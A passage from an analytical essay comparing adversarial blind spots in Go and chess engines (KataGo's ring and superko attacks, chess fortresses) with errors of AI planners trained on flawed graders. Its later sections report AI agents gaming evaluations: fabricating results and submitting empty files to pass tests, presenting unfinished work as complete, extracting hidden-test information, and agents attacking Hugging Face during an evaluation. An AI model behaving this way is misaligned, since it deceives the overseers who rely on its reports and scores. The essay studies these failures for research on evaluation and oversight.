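The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But the recapture is illegal because the attacker has arranged the board so that it would repeat an earlier position. A group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead then survives, and KataGo loses the game.

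KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's raw outputs for these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. The rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar arrangements of stones appear fairly often in real games, where they are harmless because the moves came in a different order. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and does so even in the one case where it isn't.

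The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the cyclic one, and the attack becomes less effective at high visit counts. Still, someone listing an engine's blind spots by looking for strange positions could miss this mistake. The cyclic attack's huge ring of stones is unusual enough to put an observer on guard, but the gift position contains a common shape, and whether that shape is dangerous depends on the order of earlier moves.

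### One weakness or many

To a human player, the cyclic attacks are variations on one idea. Tseng and colleagues report that the differences between them are subtle and that people find them all about equally easy to defend against. But an engine that learns to handle one version often fails on the next. A smaller group inside the ring, or a longer and thinner ring, can be enough to defeat it.

Wu's comment helps to explain how both can be true. He lists some of the ways in which cyclic positions differ:

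- how large the ring is
- whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none
- whether its stones connect solidly or loosely
- whether the group inside it is alive, dead or unsettled
- how many liberties each group has
- whether there is another ring inside the first

These features combine, so ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 types of position. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play includes many of them and very few rings. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Wu thinks this leaves the network with "tons of flaws", of which any one attacker finds one or two and then stops looking.

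Whether the weakness is narrow depends on what someone wants to do about it. A person who reviews KataGo's moves can distrust its judgement whenever a large group forms a ring, a rule that also covers versions of the attack nobody has seen yet. It is harder for a developer to train the weakness away, because each new example helps the engine against only a small share of those versions.

The experiments provide less evidence about how many other families there are. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the reliable attacks were cyclic, but most of their attackers began as copies of one that already used the cyclic attack, so this is weak evidence that KataGo has one main blind spot and few others. Two of the attackers they describe began from the earlier, non-cyclic stage. One still arrived at a cyclic attack, and the other found the gift attack. Because these two found different weaknesses,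 it would be rash to assume that the list is complete.

An attacker also has no reason to look for a second weakness while the first still works. The attacker learned the passing trick first because it was the easiest, and the cyclic attack appeared only after Wang and colleagues had blocked that trick. The number of known blind spots therefore depends partly on how many times researchers have closed one and trained the attacker again.

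### Newer KataGo networks

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and the engine has improved since then. KataGo's training site announced a large and very strong new network in April 2026. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, in August the project released transformer-based networks, which misread complicated fights less often.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks, so it is unclear how well they would resist one. The change to transformers is probably not enough by itself, given how the earlier transformer fared. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's hybrid of the two network types, which was more robust than a purely convolutional network but still failed on some cyclic positions. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview on the Go education site Go Magic, lists circular groups among the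 things Go programs still struggle with.

KataGo's loss to Shin Jin-seo in a July 2026 match is weak evidence of a blind spot. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary, so the gap between KataGo and the best humans may be smaller than they believed.

Shin's wins look like good ordinary play. In the second game, he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves without error and later won a fight in the centre, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. KataGo could lose from there without making a single error in the strict sense. Even with the two-stone handicap,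 Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently. By contrast, the expert who learned the cyclic attack from Wang and colleagues' attacker gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won.

### Fortresses in chess

People have found some blind spots without training an attacker. In chess, one side can sometimes build a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the other side can't break even with far more pieces. The position is a draw, but an engine may rate it as winning for the side with more pieces. This error is most likely in closed positions, where pawns block one another and leave the pieces few ways through. Chess players have composed positions specifically to cause this error, and one well-known example is named after the physicist Roger Penrose.

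In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested a version of AlphaZero on 53 puzzles of the kind that confuse engines, including fortresses and positions of Penrose's type. It solved 3.64% of them with a million search visits per position. People can solve most such puzzles, even though they are much weaker players overall.

In the original Penrose position, White draws by moving the king to any neighbouring white square and loses with any other move. AlphaZero's network gave the legal moves about equal probability and predicted a win for White. After the search, AlphaZero predicted a loss for White, which was also wrong.

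Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its score rose to 96.23%. To test how well this learning generalized, they trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It solved 88.24% of the unseen puzzles when they split the set at random, but only 11.76% when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another.

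As in Go, practice on a family of positions helps with similar positions but much less with more distant ones. But the chess weakness was easier to remove when the researchers already had the positions. AlphaZero solved the whole set after they also changed the counter for the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn after a long enough stretch without a capture or pawn move. The change may have helped by bringing the draw closer, so that self-play reached it more often.

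These percentages describe e but provide almost no evidence about r. The puzzles were chosen because engines get them wrong, and Zahavy and colleagues think similar positions were unlikely to have come up in AlphaZero's self-play.

### Teams of different players

If a blind spot depends on the particular style of play an engine has learned, an engine with a different style may not share it. Zahavy and colleagues tested this idea by training a team of ten AlphaZero players inside one network, with an extra input indicating which of the ten was to move. One player trained only to win. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, up to a set degree of difference.

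The players developed different habits. They castled at different times, arranged their pawns differently and often chose different moves in the same opening. For each position, every player ran its own search, and a simple rule selected one player's move based on the results.

With this rule, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. (Elo is the standard rating scale for chess, and a 50-point lead corresponds to scoring about 57% of the available points.) The best single player on the team accounted for 30 points of the gain, and different players were better in different openings. The team also solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero on five sets of hard problems. Several ordinary AlphaZero networks trained from different random starting weights also solved more puzzles together than one did alone, so part of the benefit doesn't require the special reward.

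Some of AlphaZero's blind spots are therefore accidents of a particular training run. Choosing between the players is still a problem, because the choice has to be made without the solution. When one player finds the right move and nine rate wrong moves highly, the team may well play a wrong one. Zahavy and colleagues measured the share of puzzles that at least one player solved, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing between the players.

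The cyclic weakness does not seem to be a quirk of one engine, since several developers' engines share it, as does an engine with a different type of network. A disagreement between two engines can reveal a weakness that only one of them has, but both may misjudge a ring of stones in the same way and so agree. A reviewer who compares several AI planners' answers would have the same problem if the planners' training had given them the same blind spots.

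## Whether people can understand engine errors once found

A reviewer who comes across a suspicious step in a plan still has to tell whether it is a mistake. Premise 3 is that people understand an engine's errors once someone has found them, but "understand" can mean at least four things:

- seeing that the result was bad
- verifying that a particular move was wrong
- stating a rule for when the engine fails
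- explaining the cause inside the network

A reviewer needs to verify an error to reject it, and needs a rule to know where to look for more. The cause matters most to developers, who could use it to repair the engine or predict failures nobody has seen yet.

### The ring and the gift

The cyclic attack, in which KataGo loses a large ring of stones, is easy to follow on the board. The Go expert among Wang and colleagues analysed a game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. The attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved it and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move.

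Verifying this mistake takes much less skill than KataGo has in general. More computation doesn't reliably help the engine detect it. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win its game. When allowed a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

People can also state the rule that KataGo misjudges large groups that form a ring. The best evidence for the rule comes from small changes to a position. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that the misjudgement goes away when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside it stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues made pairs of similar positions by moving or recolouring a stone or two. The change barely affected the score and didn't change the best moves, but many KataGo networks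 evaluated the two boards very differently.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) similarly tests human-readable explanations of engine evaluations on positions they should fit, positions they shouldn't, and near misses. A rule about errors would need to pass the same kind of test.

The ring rule shows where KataGo is likely to err, but it doesn't predict every error. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the project, describes how the same expert learned two later versions of the attack against a network that had already trained on ring positions. He learned one after two failed attempts and the other after more than 20. In many of those failures he had built and surrounded the ring correctly, but KataGo detected the danger in time. He finally won with a move that filled one of the ring's liberties and also threatened to cut off some of KataGo's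 other stones.

The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't legally recapture, is harder to reduce to a rule, though anyone who knows the repetition rule can verify the mistake. The expert copied the attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could build the right shapes, but KataGo didn't give away the stones. The project's page suggests that the attack has a "more opaque component". The rest of the board may have to be balanced so that KataGo doesn't find a much better move elsewhere, yet doesn't search the local area deeply enough to detect the trap.

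### Why rings fool the network

Wu's explanation of the ring error starts from the fact that each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between immediately neighbouring points on the board. Information from a distant point therefore has to travel through many layers.

A simple way to count a group's liberties would be for each stone to pass along a running total. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty, and send four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the same liberties can be counted again as the total travels around, so a nearly captured group looks safe.

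The network could avoid this by keeping track of which stones it had already counted, but that is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to favor the more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. The post's author doubted that it was a complete explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so they support his explanation.

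The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness, so the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. The result is weaker evidence about double counting, since a transformer could in principle learn the same faulty shortcut. It also doesn't rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings were too rare in training. Wu had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

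The type of network may still affect how often the error occurs. *ResTNet* (2024) tested a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, and reported that it greatly reduced a cyclic attack's average success rate from about 70%. Under its later title, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), the same work found that in a game with a ring, the hybrid gave most weight to the white stones that survived to the end, although they were spread across the whole board. But Tseng and colleagues point out that the hybrid learned from games by people and convolutional engines, while their transformer learned only from self-play. The difference in results could therefore come from the training.

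Wang and colleagues also compared the activity inside KataGo's network on a ring with its activity on the same position with the ring broken. In the 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board that the network computes) differed across the entire board. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no unusual effect on them.

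This helps locate the error but doesn't identify the faulty calculation. The networks trained on rings already differed from the older one several layers before layer 26, so the channels in that layer may be a symptom. The cause is still uncertain, even though this is the best-studied error in any game engine.

A more ordinary example is the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome can depend on a stone far away. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the superhuman engine ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, although novices learn the pattern early. Explaining how a network handles ladders is a separate research problem, which *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studied for Leela Zero.

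### Two meaningless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for errors that people could verify. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no real difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They looked for cases where an engine played well before the change and badly after it.

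KataGo, run with 800 visits, estimated the chance of winning. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed that estimate by no more than ten percentage points compared with passing. In the main tests, an engine's move counted as wrong if it lowered the estimate by at least 50 points. The engine's original move also had to remain good after the stone was added, and its new move had to be bad in both positions, so that a person could compare the two.

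Adding two stones made the networks of four engines, playing without search, choose a losing move in 92% to 97% of the games tested. The next table shows KataGo's results with different amounts of search on 19 games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. An estimate of who was winning counted as an error only if it was wrong by at least 50 points.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a wrong estimate | Games with a losing move |
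|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These rates are the share of games in which the search found at least one suitable position. Each game had about 600,000 candidates on average, so they are not error rates for single positions.

Lan and colleagues then showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. In 90% of cases, the players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and they agreed about the rest after more thought and discussion. The players also compared the engine's original move with its new one. They could always tell that the new move was wrong when the engine had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched.

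The perfect score is largely due to the study's design, because Lan and colleagues set out to find mistakes that a much weaker player could verify. They deliberately excluded another kind of blind spot, positions from famous Go problems where the engine gives the best move almost no chance. In those positions, the engine's wrong move looks reasonable to amateurs even after they know the answer.

The 70% is more informative, because the players failed to confirm the other 30% even though they were shown the better move and the errors were chosen to be obvious. Lan and colleagues explain that search removes the plainest mistakes, so the ones that remain are subtler. Stronger players might have confirmed more of the errors. But if this pattern continues, an engine's remaining errors will become harder to verify as it improves, which would count against premise 3.

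The study also found that the networks often relied too much on the most recent move, which explains some of their errors. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's outputs over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its network fell from 84% to 58%. The success rate of two-stone attacks fell only from 100% to 89%, so move order leaves many of the errors unexplained.

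### A blunder that nobody provoked

Attackers and researchers went looking for the errors described so far. In *Anatomy of a blunder* (2021), the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler examined an error from ordinary play, in a game that Leela Chess Zero lost to Stockfish in the final of a major engine tournament.

Leela, playing Black, was slightly worse but defending comfortably. It moved its king to the corner and soon afterwards retreated a bishop to the wrong square. Stockfish then sacrificed a knight. The clever defence Leela had planned failed because Stockfish could then offer its queen too. If Leela took the queen, Stockfish would give checkmate two moves later.

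Sadler used his own copy of Leela to reconstruct what had happened. On the king move, it put 98.9% of its search into the move Leela played and about 0.1% into the one Stockfish preferred. Before the losing bishop move, Leela had searched for only ten seconds, covering 1.8 million positions. Sadler's copy had to search about 8.4 million to find the knight sacrifice. His version and hardware differed from those in the tournament, so these figures are only a guide.

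Sadler describes the mistakes in human terms, as tunnel vision followed by rushing. He says only that the blunder can be "partly" explained, which seems right, because an AlphaZero-style search is designed to concentrate on the most promising move, even when that move is correct. "Tunnel vision" therefore describes what happened in this game but doesn't help much to predict the next blunder. Another of Sadler's suggestions could be more useful as a rule. In his experience, though he gives no count, the tactics that strong neural-network engines miss are often queen sacrifices that win no material in return. A network learns that giving away the queen is usually bad, so the search spends little time on such moves.

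### What it takes to refute a move

People can verify Leela's blunder because Stockfish found a refutation that anyone can play out on a board. A complete refutation also includes moves that were not played. To prove that a move was an error, someone has to show that another move would have kept the better result and that the opponent can prevent that result after the actual move.

Each part of the proof is a tree that gives one good move for the side the proof favours at each of its turns and covers every possible reply. If the other side has ten possible replies on each of three turns, there are already 1,000 lines to check.

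People can follow many refutations because they can dismiss most of the possible lines of play at a glance. In Go, for example, life-and-death problems ask whether a group of stones can survive. A player can see that moves far from the group won't help it, and the solvers in the study of these problems likewise search only the relevant part of the board.

An error is easier to understand when its refutation is short, but search tends to remove such errors. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with less search and 25 with more. After KataGo's last chance to save the game, the capture took 6.4 moves on average in the first group and 8.4 in the second. An expert can still follow sequences of either length. In some endgame problems that only a solver can settle, a person can check individual lines but has to trust the program for the rest.

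A checker can confirm an engine's error without being a strong player. Lan and colleagues also tested a program for NoGo, a game with no human experts, in which capturing stones is illegal. Their checker was an older type of program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network under test. In half of the 20 games they searched, they found an error that this checker could confirm.

### What would refute a plan

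No set of rules determines what follows each step of a plan, so a reviewer can't always work out what it would lead to. For example, a planner might advise a city to close two of its ten ambulance stations and have crews wait at roadside posts instead.

If the budget for a plan to reposition ambulances doesn't add up, a reviewer can show that on paper. If the plan depends on a bridge too weak for an ambulance, an inspection can reveal that before any ambulances are moved. Checking whether ambulances will arrive sooner takes more work, but the reviewer can simulate last year's emergency calls with the ambulances in their new positions. This is fairly close to playing out a line in chess, because where ambulances wait has little effect on when people fall ill.

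The plan may also assume that crews will accept working from the roadside. A three-month trial in one district would give some evidence, but crews who put up with the conditions for three months might still resign after two years. The city might then discover that the assumption was wrong only after it had closed and sold the stations.

Even after a bad result, the reviewer would have to show that another available plan would have done better to prove that the advice was an error, just as a chess player has to show that another move would have avoided the loss.

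People can spot some contradictions without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards. They also found that the language model GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. A reviewer could similarly ask a planner the same question with irrelevant details changed. Conflicting answers would prove that at least one was wrong before anyone acted on either. But the check wouldn't show which one, and a planner that made the same mistake every time would pass.

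### The selection objection

People can understand most of the errors in this section, at least well enough to verify them. That could be because engine errors are usually understandable, or because the understandable ones are the ones people find.

If people find comprehensible errors more easily than incomprehensible ones, the known errors can greatly overstate the share that is comprehensible. Suppose an engine has 100 distinct errors, half of them comprehensible, and people find 40% of the comprehensible errors and 2% of the others. They then know of 21 errors and understand 20 of them. About 95% of the known errors are comprehensible, compared with 50% of all the engine's errors. Of the 79 errors still undiscovered, 49 are incomprehensible.

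If only ten of the 100 errors were comprehensible, people would find four of those ten and, on average, 1.8 of the other 90. About 69% of the known errors would then be comprehensible, compared with 10% of all the errors.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, identified failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that its search hides. Someone who only watches the games would have no reason to suspect these failures, but they might matter in a position where the search doesn't correct them.

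A natural reply to the objection is that solvers and trained attackers find errors without needing to understand them. This is true of solvers, which can check every position of a given type, but the errors they find are often harder to understand than the famous ones. They include chess mistakes that matter only because of a checkmate dozens of moves away, and mistakes in Go endgames where all the plausible moves look equally good. Solver evidence tends to support the objection, although it comes only from positions simple enough to solve.

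Trained attackers support premise 3 better. Training rewarded them for winning, with no bonus for doing so in a way people could follow, and they still found the ring attack. However, their discoveries aren't a random sample of engine errors. An attacker keeps using an error only if it can cause it repeatedly, and a repeatable pattern is probably easier for people to describe than a one-off miscalculation.

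Some of what the attackers found was also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' expert studied games from different stages of the ring attacker's training. Early on, the attacker could beat a weak KataGo network that played without search, but the expert couldn't find a consistent strategy that people could understand. Clear patterns appeared later, when the attacker learned to beat stronger networks. This contrasts with Lan and colleagues' result, in which more search made errors harder to verify. Perhaps a stronger network has fewer scattered weaknesses, so an attacker has to exploit a systematic one.

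A better test of premise 3 would be to ask strong players to verify and explain each error in a random sample of those a solver had found. Lan and colleagues came closest with their 100 examples, but they had designed their search to skip errors that people would find hard to recognise.

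## Planning without a clear win signal

Planners would show the same pattern of errors as game engines only if they shared its causes (premise 4). In engines, the pattern comes partly from training on the win signal, the undisputed result of each game, but developers have to train most planners on a weaker signal.

### How a lost game corrects an engine

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that AlphaZero's training uses the result of each self-play game as the target for every position in that game. If the value network rated a position at +0.6 for a player who went on to lose, the result is −1 and the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. Training reduces this error by lowering the estimate.

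The result of one game is a crude guide to the value of a position, because a player may lose from a good position by blundering later. Estimates of that value become reliable only over many games. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or about 2.9 billion comparisons between a predicted result and an actual one.

Search also focuses these corrections on positions the network overrates. It favours moves that lead to highly rated positions, so when the network overrates some kind of position, the engine tends to play into it and lose, and training on those losses lowers the rating. Ratings that are too low are harder to correct because the engine avoids those positions. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities during self-play so that the engine sometimes tries moves that lead to them.

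A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to choose overrated plans in the same way. But training can correct the mistake only if a later result shows that the score was wrong.

### What takes the place of a win

Developers train planners with human ratings, model graders, automated tests and proxy measures. Any of these can give a bad plan a good mark.

Human raters can be wrong in consistent ways, and an agent that learns from their ratings will learn those errors too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples come from AI safety research, where someone has to decide, for instance, how much a laboratory test implies about a system's behaviour in the world.

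A model grader is a language model that scores another model's work. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs of responses for testing such graders, partly on questions of law, policy and compliance. Each pair contains a good response and one with a fault that might fool the grader. Some of the bad responses cite fake authorities, and others leave out a required step of the reasoning or answer a slightly different question in polished prose. *HARVE* also proposes a repair that edits the grader to ignore what bad responses that have already fooled it have in common. Someone has to find examples of the weakness first, as with the hand-made ring positions in KataGo's training.

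Automated tests check only what their programmers thought to check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The test checked for numbers in the right format and a file with the right name. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made up plausible numbers, submitted an empty file and passed.

A proxy measure is a quantity that usually goes along with success. Even in a game, a program has no win signal if its developer rewards points instead of winning. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite a program that learned to get a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. Similarly, a city might judge an ambulance plan by the average response time. A planner could shorten the average by moving crews from outlying villages to the centre, where most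 of the calls come from, but people in the villages would wait much longer.

### Choosing the plan with the highest score

Suppose a planner drafts N plans and keeps the one its grader scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Let V be a plan's true value and X the grader's error, so that the score is

U = V + X

Assume that V and X are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average plan is then worth 0, and the grader is right on average.

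The score has a standard deviation of √2. Since V and X vary equally, a plan that scores u is on average worth u/2, and the grader overrates it by the other u/2.

The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average, so the best of ten plans scores about 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. For 1,000 plans, the highest draw is about 3.24, so the best plan scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The grader is unbiased across plans in general, but picking the highest score favours plans the grader has overrated. On average, it overrates the chosen plan by about 1.1 when there are ten plans and by about 2.3 when there are 1,000.

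The planner often makes an error, in the sense that it chooses a plan worse than an available alternative. The truly best of 1,000 plans has an average value of about 3.2, so the planner loses nearly a full point by relying on this grader. It still does far better than it would by picking at random, and it does better when it considers more plans.

That changes if the grader occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 happens to contain something that makes the grader score it 10, regardless of its true value. If such a plan is among the drafts, the planner will pick it, and its true value will be 0 on average.

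| Plans considered | True value of the choice, normal errors only | True value if one plan in 1,000 fools the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With ten plans, the chance that at least one fools the grader is only 1%, so the flaw hardly matters. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is close to certain. Testing the grader on a hundred ordinary plans would probably miss the problem, and a more powerful planner would then run into it.

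Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the grader's errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the plans' true values, and the two are independent, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In words, as the planner raises the score it requires, the expected value of a plan that reaches that score falls back to that of a random plan. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, as with the normal distribution, the expected value instead keeps growing as long as better plans exist.

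*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the top score in best-of-N can grow only about as fast as a power of log N. This limits how inflated the score can become, but it doesn't show that the chosen plan is any good.

The independence of scoring errors matters as much as the tails of their distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A single right answer usually outscores a single wrong one. But if a planner independently draws 500 of each, the top score will almost always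 belong to a wrong answer, even though both sets of scores are normally distributed.

Experiments have produced this kind of decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), one grader stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels for training another. Under best-of-N selection by the second grader, the first grader's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on factors such as the grader's size and training data. R rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. R also eventually fell under reinforcement learning against the same kind of grader, so the problem isn't limited to planners that draft many plans and choose one.

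Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small open-source graders and mostly found scores that looked close to normally distributed. If the errors were independent of the answer's true quality, graders like these shouldn't produce the decline, so the researchers suspect that the errors depend on it. Nobody knows whether that also holds for the graders of today's planners.

### Errors that look like successes

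Training against a grader removes the errors it detects, so those that remain are concentrated where the grader is weak. Bowkis and colleagues likewise expect the mistakes of research agents trained for human approval to cluster among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

This is a kind of clustering, so premise 2 (that the remaining errors cluster in blind spots) still holds in a sense. But the blind spots are the grader's, and the errors can occur in common situations. For example, if a grader tends to overlook missing costs, a planner may learn to leave costs out of ordinary budgets.

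The lack of a clear win signal weakens premise 3, that people understand the errors once found, even more. In the earlier example of a plan with 200 decisions, a reviewer who recognised every error they looked at caught 1.8 errors on average by checking the right 20 decisions. If people recognise only one in five of the errors that survive grading, the same check catches an average of 0.36.

When KataGo loses a ring of stones, players can also see that something went wrong and go back to find the move responsible. But if a bad plan gets a high score, nothing in the training process flags the error, and the people who rely on the score have no reason to look for one.

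Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes its author's experience working with agents under these conditions. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, often left large tasks unfinished while presenting them as complete. Runs that involved cheating could look better than runs that accomplished more. He had other AI instances review the work, but these reviewers sometimes believed the write-ups too, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

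This is one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, and he says the problem probably shows up less in ordinary use. He attributes it mainly to poor grading in training. He estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

### Controlled studies of reward hacking

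Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Researchers can measure it by building tasks where they know what the exploit would look like.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more.

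People don't usually give planners impossible tasks on purpose, so tests with an honest solution are more informative. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents built models to predict numbers or labels from tables of data. In one task, several records came from the same source, such as a single customer. An agent could learn the general pattern or look up other records from the same source and copy what they had in common. Copying raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden test, where all the sources were new.

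Two model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on a task with random labels, where the honest answer was that there was nothing to learn. On the number-prediction tasks, the typical hacked run did far worse on the hidden test than on the public one, while the typical honest run did about as well on both. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

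Prasad and colleagues told the agents to optimise the public score, so many of them arguably did as asked. But in half the runs the instructions also warned against exploiting leaks and duplicates, and the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in the transcripts of most of their hacked runs.

A reward hack is good by the standard that the planner was trained on and bad by the standard that people care about, so training that rewards the score will encourage it. No engine error in the game record is like this, because an engine's blunder is bad by the standard that the engine was trained on.

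Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on longer office-style tasks with data and code, and found lower rates, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but went through much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning raises the rate.

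The tasks came in chains of up to seven steps. Agents could check their own work on the first four steps, for example by counting records. The fifth step was the first with grading criteria hidden from the agent, and the rate of exploits rose sharply in chains that reached it. Much of an open-ended plan resembles the fifth step, because the planner can't find out in advance whether the plan will work.

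Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat, and all 13 models cheated more on them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%, although the second increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and also found that most of them cheated more as the games got harder. Agents that remembered earlier games tended to cheat again if they had cheated before.

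Engines also err more on hard positions. But an engine that can't find a good move plays a bad one, which its opponent may punish. An agent that can't do a task may instead find a way to pass the evaluation without doing it, so its failures on hard tasks can be harder to see than its failures on easy ones.

The studies don't give a general rate of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, while its successor, Opus 4.6, cheated in 76% of its *BAITBENCH* runs. The models and definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. An agent's rate of reward hacking, like an engine's error rate, depends heavily on the problems it faces.

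### How METR counted cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested the model on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). Some submissions, for instance, extracted information about hidden tests.

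The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three are for the same model on the same tasks.

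In a second case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The records were so extensive that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it warns that these agents were often unreliable.

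One incident shows that this can happen, though not how often. Board games exclude the possibility. AlphaZero can only make legal moves, and none of them changes how the rules score the game. A language-model agent acts in the same world as its grader, so one way to raise its score is to study or alter the grader.

### Planners with something close to a win signal

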